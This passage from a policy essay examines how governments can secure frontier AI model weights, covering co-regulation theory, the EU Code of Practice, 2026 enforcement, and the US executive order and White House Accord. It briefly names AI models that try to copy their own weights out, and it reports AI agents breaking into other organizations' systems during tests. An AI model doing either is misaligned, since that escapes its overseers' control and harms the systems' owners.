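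Economists have also looked for threats that remain after a company agrees to cooperate. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, considered a scheme in which the government shares farmers' costs of reducing water pollution but imposes controls or taxes if water quality misses a target. Passa and Xepapadeas (2004) found that a regulator could get every company to join and comply by committing in advance to certain probabilities of legislation and inspection. Both schemes require someone to measure the result. Officials can test a river for pollution, but they can't judge a developer's security only by whether its model weights have been stolen, because a developer that has lost none may have been lucky.

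### One developer's lapse and everyone's law

An agency that practices responsive regulation deals with one company at a time, but a legislature usually writes one law for a whole industry. Developers that kept their promises would have to obey the law along with the one that broke them, and they could not expect Congress to repeal it as soon as the offender reformed. The nearest equivalent to such a law in Ayres and Braithwaite is their second pyramid, which applies to whole industries.

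A shared penalty gives each developer less reason to comply. If five developers have all adopted the $150 million package and one drops it, the chance of a mandate rises by 10 percentage points. The developer that drops it saves $90 million and bears an expected cost of $40 million, so it gains by breaking the agreement. The combined expected cost to all five is $200 million. The other four would like to stop it, but they cannot easily inspect a competitor's defenses or punish it for weak ones.

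Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely. Because there are few frontier developers, each may realize that its own failure could trigger legislation, which should weaken the temptation but may not remove it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, were somewhat more hopeful. In their model, an industry must meet a joint pollution target or face a tax, and some companies have a reason to take part even though others free-ride.

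That works for pollution because one factory's extra cuts can make up for another's failure. But excellent security at four developers does not protect the model weights of a fifth with poor security. A thief can target the fifth, even though the other four may have more valuable models. An agreement on weight security therefore needs nearly every developer with a dangerous model to comply.

### When the state is too weak to threaten

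Governments that most need companies' help are often least able to threaten them. Börzel explains that as the state grows stronger, companies have more reason to cooperate, but the state has less reason to share decisions with them. A weak government also fears that the companies will capture it. Cooperation should therefore work best when a government is strong enough to make a believable threat but still needs what companies know.

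A rich country can have this problem in a particular field. Börzel notes that a government's capacity depends on its staff, its expertise, coordination between agencies and how many people can block a decision. According to a 2007 feature in *Resources*, an environmental policy magazine, officials mostly used voluntary programs for pollutants they did not yet regulate and for which legislation might be hard to obtain. If so, officials relied on voluntary programs where the threat of a law was weak.

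Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that cooperation can work even without a strong threat from the government concerned, because other pressures can take its place. Börzel describes four:

- Companies may fear that nobody will provide something they need, which Börzel calls the shadow of anarchy. Multinationals in South Africa fought HIV/AIDS for this reason, but companies may limit such help to employees and their families. A developer might likewise protect its weights only as far as a theft would hurt the developer itself.
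- A foreign government or international organization may make the threat instead. The European Union could do this to American developers that sell there, though it still takes a strong state somewhere.
- Customers may punish a company that behaves badly. This works best for well-known brands whose buyers care about the issue, and a developer's customers can see little of how it guards its weights.
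- A community or a company's peers may insist on certain standards. South African mining companies put pressure on one another because one bad company could lower share prices across the industry.

Börzel doubts that incentives alone can sustain cooperation. Incentives may lead companies to make a commitment and keep it for a while, but companies will comply in the long run only if they accept the norm as their own, which takes argument and persuasion. In *Effective Governance Under Anarchy*, Börzel and Risse (2021) put more weight on fair institutions, legitimate leaders and trust among citizens in explaining why places with weak states can still be well governed.

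Scholars disagree about where such trust comes from. The political scientist Margaret Levi, whose work Börzel discusses, argued that people trust others to obey shared rules because the government can enforce them. If Levi is right, developers that trust one another to protect their weights may lose that trust once they no longer expect the government to act against one that cheats.

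## The view that law should set the duty and industry should help write the rules

If developers trust one another only while they expect a government to act against those who cheat, legislators can write the duty to protect model weights into law before anyone does. Supporters of co-regulation and meta-regulation want the law to set what a developer must achieve and leave much of the detail to people who know its systems. Developers and officials would still have much to negotiate, but developers could not opt out of the duty.

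The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker made the case for meta-regulation, in which the law pushes companies to regulate themselves properly, in *The Open Corporation* (2002). A company can follow a regulator's instructions exactly while its managers never think about their purpose. Self-regulation of the kind Parker wanted takes commitment from senior managers, and skilled staff with enough authority to change everyday business decisions. She described the checking as three loops of learning. The company tests and corrects its own controls, the regulator judges how well the company does this, and the regulator then improves its own methods using what it has learned from many companies. For example, a developer's security team might try to copy the weights and succeed. An inspector would later ask what the company changed, and might advise other developers to run the same test.

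In *Smart Regulation*, written with Darren Sinclair, Gunningham and Grabosky (1998) reached a similar position from their work on environmental policy. They argued that governments should combine tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. An industry's own program brings technical knowledge and peer pressure, while the law reaches companies that refuse to join. Insurers and banks can help check compliance. Gunningham and Grabosky also thought gradual escalation was too risky where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. For model weights, that points to a legal duty from the start, even if officials enforce it gently.

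### When a required plan works better than a fixed rule

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer explained when a government should regulate a company's planning. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and usually to carry out the plan and keep records. The alternatives are to require particular equipment, or to require a result and let the company decide how to reach it.

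Food safety was one of their examples. A meat plant has to work out where contamination could occur in its process, set a limit at each of those points (such as a minimum cooking temperature), monitor it and record what staff did when something went wrong. Inspectors can then check the plant's reasoning and records as well as the cleanliness of the building. Inspectors could not test every piece of meat, and a rule written for a sausage factory would make little sense in a slaughterhouse.

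Coglianese and Lazer thought the best approach depended mainly on how easily officials can measure results and how much companies differ.

| | Companies are much alike | Companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can easily measure the result | Fixed measures or a required result | A required result |
| Officials cannot easily measure the result | Fixed measures | A required plan |

Model weight security belongs mostly in the bottom right. Officials cannot measure it by counting thefts, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. One developer may also run models in its own data centers while another rents computers from several cloud companies, so a rule about who may enter the building would mean something different for each. The developer's engineers know which programs can read the weights and which of those programs the business could do without. An official would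 need months to learn this, and the engineers may have rebuilt the system by then.

A regulator could require some measures without asking for a plan, such as multifactor login and encryption of stored weights, because every developer can use them. The case for planning is stronger for the costly measures at RAND's higher security levels, such as hardware limits on outgoing data. A limit that works for a model in testing might make one with millions of users unusable. The developer would then ask for an exemption from a fixed rule, whereas a planning duty would require it to find another way to stop someone copying the weights and explain why it should work.

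### Whether companies would produce paperwork instead of security

A company that has to write a security plan may put its effort into the document rather than into security. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the American legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that companies' internal compliance programs are often window dressing. American law reduced penalties for companies that had such programs, although Krawiec found little evidence that the programs prevented wrongdoing. An AI developer could likewise appoint a security committee and train its staff while hundreds of engineers still had access to the model weights.

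There is also evidence that planning duties can work. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that had required plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. But the plants also had to report their releases to a public register, which gave neighbors and officials a rough check on whether the plans worked. Nobody publishes a comparable yearly figure for how close an AI developer's model weights came to being stolen.

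Whether a developer does the work or only writes about it depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose the security package from the earlier examples, which has a net cost to the developer of $90 million a year, has become a legal duty. A convincing plan that nobody follows costs $10 million, so pretending saves $80 million. The AI Act's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. If the developer expects the maximum fine whenever the regulator catches it, it will do the work if it thinks the yearly chance of being caught is above 80/600, or about 13 percent.

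A developer with a turnover of $2 billion faces a fine of at most $60 million, so on these figures pretending to comply is cheaper than complying, even if the regulator always finds out. A model's weights are just as dangerous when a small company trained them, so the regulator also needs the power to order such a developer to make repairs or stop the model.

Officials are more likely to catch a security plan that exists only on paper if they test it. An outside team can try to break in, and an inspector can pick ten people from the access list and ask why each needs to be on it. Employees can report controls that they know are not in place. All of this takes skilled staff, and a regulator without them will end up checking only whether the plan has the required sections.

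### The legal duty behind the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed attempt to apply these ideas to frontier developers. It rests on a chain of articles in the AI Act:

- Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These are broadly the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
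- Article 56 tells the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, to encourage codes of practice that explain how to meet such duties.
- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if it wishes.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
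- Article 101 provides the fines. They apply to breaches of the duties, and also to developers that ignore a request for information, give misleading answers or refuse access for an evaluation.

The Code gives specific meaning to the word "adequate" in Article 55, which could otherwise mean almost anything. Independent experts, not the companies, drafted the Code in consultation with developers, civil society and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the Act, the Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafters had not produced an adequate code by August 2025. Developers that disliked a draft therefore had to compare it with rules they might have liked less, and the Commission could have carried out this threat without returning to legislators.

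Signing the Code does not give a developer a legal presumption of conformity under the Act, although commentators often claim it does. This presumption means that a regulator must treat the developer as compliant unless the regulator can show otherwise. Article 55 grants it to developers that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, developers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker. The safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its obligations. A signatory whose defenses turn out to be poor could therefore be fined even if it had followed the whole chapter.

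### What signatories promise about model weights

In the Code's Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate protection against theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release for as long as a model exists, unless they publish its weights. Each signatory first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must cover at least non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors".

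Samwald and colleagues write that a signatory should be able to stop a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. RAND designed SL3 for a similar class of attackers. Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out.

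The Security Goal does not mention state attackers. A signatory must include them only if it counts them among the "other expected threat actors", given its models' current and expected capabilities. After the espionage cases and official warnings of recent years, a leading American developer could hardly claim to expect no interest from foreign intelligence services. But the developer makes that judgment first, and the Code sets no minimum for how skilled a state attacker the developer's defenses must stop. The governments most worried about weight theft worry mainly about other states, so this is the Code's largest gap as a tool for weight security.

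An appendix then lists security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. The rules for weights apply to "unreleased" parameters. Commitment 6 runs until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, so "unreleased" most naturally covers any model whose weights outsiders cannot download, including one already on sale through an app. For these models, signatories promise to:

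- keep a secure register of every device and place that holds a copy, with alerts if anyone copies the weights to an unmanaged device
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypt them only into memory that does not keep them
- approve each person and program that needs access, and check the list at least every six months
- harden the software through which people and programs reach the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave
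- run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights, train staff to recognize insider threats, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out

Much of this resembles RAND's middle levels. The chapter has nothing like the fully isolated network or the eight independent layers of defense at SL5. It also gives no figure for how fast data may leave or how many people may have access, so two signatories could make the same promise and protect their weights very differently.

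A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the change in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report also describes the Security Goal, the defenses and how they meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. This is management-based regulation as Coglianese and Lazer described it, since a company can choose its own method but has to show its reasoning.

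The AI Office receives these reports but does not have to approve them before a release. It also receives each signatory's safety and security framework, which describes the defenses the company will need as its models become more dangerous. The signatory reviews its framework at least once a year, and the review has to cover any failure to follow the framework. If the company discovers that someone has taken its weights, it has to send a first report within five days, but this deadline doesn't help if the company never finds out.

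The Code gives developers room to avoid outside review. Its objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", through regular reviews "as appropriate". A developer confident in its own security team could argue that it needs no outside reviewers, even though overconfidence is one of the problems they should catch. The Code also asks for frequent attempted break-ins and tests of staff integrity, but the company's own employees can run these.

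Parker's influence, or at least her kind of thinking, is easier to see in Commitment 8, which concerns how a company organizes itself. One way to meet it is to have a board committee oversee the risks and an executive who does not also run research or products monitor them. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report with a checklist for this commitment. A security chief with direct access to the board has a better chance of delaying a release than one who reports to the head of product. But as Krawiec complains, a company can also set up the committee and ignore it.

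### The exemption for models that open ones have overtaken

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing weights when better ones are free, and the developer could instead spend the money on protecting its stronger models.

The exemption will cover more models as open ones improve. If open models trailed the frontier by eight months, for example, a developer's promise to protect a new model would lapse after about eight months, even if that model still earned most of the developer's revenue. After that, the developer would have only commercial reasons to guard it.

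Comparing models is also hard because the exemption does not say which capabilities count or who decides. A closed model might do worse than an open one on general tests but better at finding software vulnerabilities. On a strict reading, that model is not inferior, so its developer must keep protecting it. A model that only equals an open one does not qualify for the exemption either. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still ask how a developer protects a model that the Code's commitment no longer covers.

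### Who signed, and what remains voluntary

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on weight security as the full signatories. It has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

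Meta refused to sign the Code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that the company saw it as a brake on innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Many of the smaller signatories do not train models advanced enough for Commitment 6 to matter, so the number of signatories is less significant than the presence of nearly all the leading American developers.

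A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its measures and explain how they meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories expected smaller fines. Article 101 gives some basis for this, since it requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when setting a fine.

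| | Developer that signed | Developer that did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate security for the most capable models | Legal duty | Legal duty |
| The Code's particular measures | Promised, with equivalent alternatives allowed | Optional, but a likely benchmark |
| Explaining its security to the AI Office | On the Code's timetable | By its own method, probably with more questions |
| Answering formal requests for information | Legal duty | Legal duty |
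| Leaving the Code | Allowed at any time | Does not apply |

A developer chooses only how to prove that it has met the duty. Even that choice is limited, because a company that does not sign the Code but compares its defenses with the Code's measures has accepted the Code as the standard. The choice matters more where the Code's measures go beyond what the Commission could easily prove that Article 55 requires. The article does not mention six-monthly access reviews or a register of copies, so a signatory that withdrew would keep its legal duty but could argue that it met the duty without them.

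The arrangement also addresses part of the free-rider problem in purely voluntary agreements. If the Commission uses its powers, a developer that breaks its promise faces its own investigation and fine, rather than prompting a stricter law that also binds the companies that kept theirs.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The duty in Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. During that year, it depended on developers' goodwill even for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

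The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, accessing models for evaluation, ordering corrections and imposing fines, according to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Eight days later, a further regulation setting out the procedures for evaluations and fines came into force, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. The AI Office also opened a channel through which developers' employees can securely report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An engineer could use it to report that a developer has not implemented its security plan.

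The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, except that the developer already has a binding duty when the talks begin.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers, though published accounts give different dates. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A lawyers' note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs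 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to that interview, the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which began on Monday 24 August, so Mätzler's date fits.

Accounts also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about security. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. But Euractiv and Mondaq connect that number with copyright and training data. The security questions went to a smaller group that included some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every developer, because it had been in close contact with some for months. She said the main concern was how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model.

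Developers must answer the letters, even though these were titled "Simple request for information". Some of the confusion comes from a separate procedure for AI systems, the products built on models. Under that procedure, according to Mondaq, a company need not reply to a simple request but risks a fine if it replies with false information. Requests to developers of general-purpose models come under Article 91, under which the developer "shall supply the information requested". Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that such requests would become "mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

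The Commission would probably not immediately fine a company that ignored its first letter. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request and that the company risks a fine if it still does not reply. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so sending one seems to be a matter of procedure and does not make the first letter optional.

The requests had produced few public results by early December. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, including some from Chinese companies, and notes that a request does not by itself establish a breach. The Commission had announced no fine for poor weight security. It may have privately persuaded developers to close gaps, which would count as a success, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened or enforcement was just slow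 to start.

The press has reported a more serious step involving OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the Commission was investigating both companies, though Constantin had not verified this independently. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, which is how escalation is supposed to work.

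The AI Office may not have enough people to check whether developers do what their security documents describe. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported about 125 staff in total in October, and quoted Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, calling for more technical staff and political backing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for general-purpose models alone. A specialist team needs weeks to test one developer's defenses properly. With a few dozen people for all AI safety work, the office will have to accept most security reports largely on trust. In the earlier example, that lowers the chance of catching a plan that exists only on paper.

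Foreign governments can also hinder EU oversight. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Mythos after American export control orders. The Code also lets signatories redact parts of their Model Reports if national security law requires it. Those redactions could well cover an American developer's defenses against foreign spies, so the AI Office could have trouble reading the pages that matter most for weight security.

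### Whether the duty reaches a model inside the laboratory

Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether the Act covers models still being tested by their developers. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament concluded that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express. Lawyers whom Constantin cites also think the exclusion puts testing outside the Act.

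The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told The New Indian Express that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 of the Act gives this position some support, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Commission also points out that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a duty that would make little sense if the law did not apply to models before their release.

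Neither argument settles the matter. The exclusion in Article 2 is broad, and a court could read Article 55 as covering only models that later reach the European market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an agent that escapes by accident. The Commission has a stronger case if the tested model was already on the market, because the exclusion ends once a model goes on the market.

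Weight security matters a great deal in the months before release, because a developer's newest model is usually its most capable and a thief who takes it during testing gets it before any customer does. Regnier's condition is also poorly suited to theft. If someone copied unreleased weights from a server in California, the EU might feel no effect until the thief used them, long after the developer could have done anything about it.

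Companies that signed the Code have promised to protect their models throughout development, regardless of what Article 2 excludes. If the lawyers are right, that promise would be the only European protection for a model's weights before release. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time.

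## The view that partnership works without a mandate

A developer that is free to abandon its security promises may still keep them, because a theft would hurt the developer too. Supporters of purely voluntary partnership think this self-interest, along with the help governments can offer, is enough to sustain cooperation. They include senior members of the American government. When the White House announced an agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

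### The case for leaving security voluntary

Supporters argue that a developer doesn't need to be ordered to guard its model weights, because it has commercial reasons to protect a file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

Supporters of partnership also expect companies to be more candid when officials cannot use what they disclose to punish them. Suppose an engineer discovers that an intruder spent the weekend on a server close to the model weights. In a partnership, the head of security can call CISA on Monday morning. If the same call could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will want to approve every sentence, and they may conclude that the company does not have to report at all. Opponents answer that a law can require the report, even from companies that now keep quiet, and also bar regulators from using it as grounds for a penalty. Supporters doubt that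 developers would trust such a law, since protection from one agency may not stop another agency from penalizing them or a private plaintiff from suing.

Written rules also go out of date. A statute that copied RAND's measures in 2024 might already need amending, because AI models have since made weaker attackers more capable. Co-regulation avoids much of this problem by leaving the details out of the law. Supporters of voluntary partnership can still object that a developer's engineers usually learn of a new attack before officials do, but knowing earlier helps only if the developer acts on it.

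Finally, supporters worry that compliance costs help rivals abroad. At the September signing, Trump said the race with China would probably have no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But a stolen model helps a rival too, and which effect is larger depends on how much a security measure delays releases. Suppose a theft would wipe out an American lead of seven months, and a set of measures lowers the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. The measures then protect 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 months of lead on average, or about four days. If they delay a release by two weeks, they lose more lead than they protect. If they lowered the chance of theft by 20 points, they would offset a delay of about six weeks.

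The argument is therefore strong against measures that slow a developer down for a small gain in security. It is much weaker against measures that only cost money, and it does not account for the harm a criminal group could do with the same weights.

### Where a developer's own interest stops

A self-interested developer will protect its weights against its own losses, which are smaller than society's. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a theft costs society $20 billion, including the developer's loss of $2 billion.

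| Attackers the defenses stop | Yearly cost of defenses | Yearly chance of theft | Cost plus the developer's expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | $20 million | 10% | $220 million | $2,020 million |
| Criminal gangs and insiders | $60 million | 4% | $140 million | $860 million |
| Most state operations | $200 million | 2% | $240 million | $600 million |
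| Top-priority state operations | $400 million | 0.5% | $410 million | $500 million |

The developer does best by stopping criminals and insiders and going no further, while society does best with the strongest defenses. Defending against most state operations as well would cost another $140 million a year and lower the chance of theft by 2 points. That reduction is worth $40 million to the developer and $400 million to everyone. Left to itself, a developer will strengthen its defenses only when:

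extra cost ≤ fall in the chance of theft × the developer's own loss

Here its own loss would have to be at least $7 billion ($140 million / 0.02), or about $13 billion for the strongest defenses.

Supporters can reply that $7 billion is not much for the largest developers. A company worth $500 billion would lose that much if a theft lowered its value by 1.4 percent. But the loss depends on who steals the model's weights. Criminals who put the weights online would create a free competitor, and customers would leave. A foreign intelligence service that quietly used the model to find software vulnerabilities would take no customers, and the public might never hear of it. The developer's loss could therefore be smallest from the kind of theft that worries governments most.

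A better reply is that the state should pay for defense against other states, just as ports aren't expected to buy their own anti-aircraft missiles. If the government in the example covered a little over $100 million of the extra $140 million, defense against most state operations would be worthwhile for the developer without a mandate. The government could contribute staff vetting, break-in tests or a secure building instead of cash. This support would close much of the gap for measures with a clear price. It would work less well for access limits that slow research, because only the developer knows what those limits cost it, and it has reason to exaggerate.

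### The June 2026 order on reviewing models before release

American policy in 2026 followed a version of this view in which the government brings companies together and they police themselves. On June 2, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as a voluntary partnership among the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, and explicitly says it is not intended to create a licensing or preclearance system.

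The executive order calls for a voluntary review of the most advanced models by federal agencies 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on May 21 but pulled back because he thought it might harm American competitiveness, so that concern can evidently delay even a voluntary measure.

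EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that the order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". But the review mainly covers what a model can do, and officials can't tell from a model's test results who could copy its weights. The review could help indirectly, because officials could learn from it which models foreign intelligence services will want most. By then, the weights may have been on the developer's servers for months.

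Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). One reason to take part is that a developer whose model can find flaws in banking software does not want one of its own customers to carry out the first attack. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to a small group of partners, including banks and big technology companies, and added another 150 organizations on the day Trump signed. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) adds that participation may become an industry norm, which would make a refusal look suspicious. Supporters can fairly count Anthropic's decision to limit access as evidence that developers restrain themselves without a mandate, but that decision concerned misuse by customers, where a scandal would quickly hurt the developer.

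### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". The companies set dates for these layers at a meeting with officials on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

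| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
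| External auditor or evaluator | Let an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive the reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

None of the Accord's four layers mentions the theft of model weights. Under the first, companies should monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but cybersecurity here refers to the damage a model could do to other people's systems. The Accord followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the Accord's controls suit that problem. They might stop a model from sending its own weights to an outside server, but they would do little to stop an engineer from copying the weights to a USB drive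 or a foreign intelligence service from stealing them after breaking into the network.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add weight security at those meetings. The schedule announced in December does not cover weight security. It also requires each company to hire an auditor a month before the company must have minimum standards for the auditor to check, and it sets no deadline for the auditor's first report.

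The Accord's signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they promised to carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. The mention of legislation is a weak threat, if it is one at all, because it sets no date and does not make legislation depend on the companies failing. Congress could just as well codify the steps because they had worked. Supporters would say that companies willing to sign such a statement have little to hide.

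Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Other law could still give signatories a reason to stay in it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A developer sued for negligence would have trouble explaining why it abandoned safeguards its competitors kept. Because the Accord does not mention model weights, this pressure does not yet extend to protecting them.

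The non-signers also include companies that hold model weights. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, and both companies run data centers that host leading developers' models.

On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. Candor can therefore be risky for a developer even without a security mandate, because Ferguson could use what it tells the task force about its weaknesses in his work at the FTC.

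### Who chooses the auditor

The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls this a critical gap, because the signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might review controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that a favorable report leaves out the largest risks.

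The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Some of the article's proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate, would bring business to companies like Schellman. But the Accord does not define independence, as anyone can confirm by reading it. This would be a problem even if Desai had nothing to sell, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset the developer.

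Supporters of voluntary partnership can answer that auditors need a reputation for honesty, since nobody pays for a certificate that customers ignore. This works when customers eventually find out which certificates were worthless, but with weight security they might never find out, because a theft can go unnoticed. The signatories could agree on stricter rules for auditors at their regular meetings, but they would then be setting the standards for their own audits. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) describes the same pattern in AI more widely, with providers increasingly setting the standards that measure their own systems. The meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

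### Private bodies that could discipline developers

In another version of the view, a private body disciplines companies, as the American nuclear industry's own inspection body does. The closest equivalent for frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Members stay partly because they receive one another's warnings. Expulsion would be an awkward penalty for poor security, however, because the expelled developer would know even less about the people trying to steal from it.

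A stricter body may follow. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to set standards for the industry, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. A body without Meta could still improve its members' defenses, but it would have no authority over Meta, whose models are also worth stealing.

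In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a way to attract reluctant companies. A government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could decline, but those that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused with their models. A developer that broke the standards could lose this protection, and a private body that ignored violations could lose its license.

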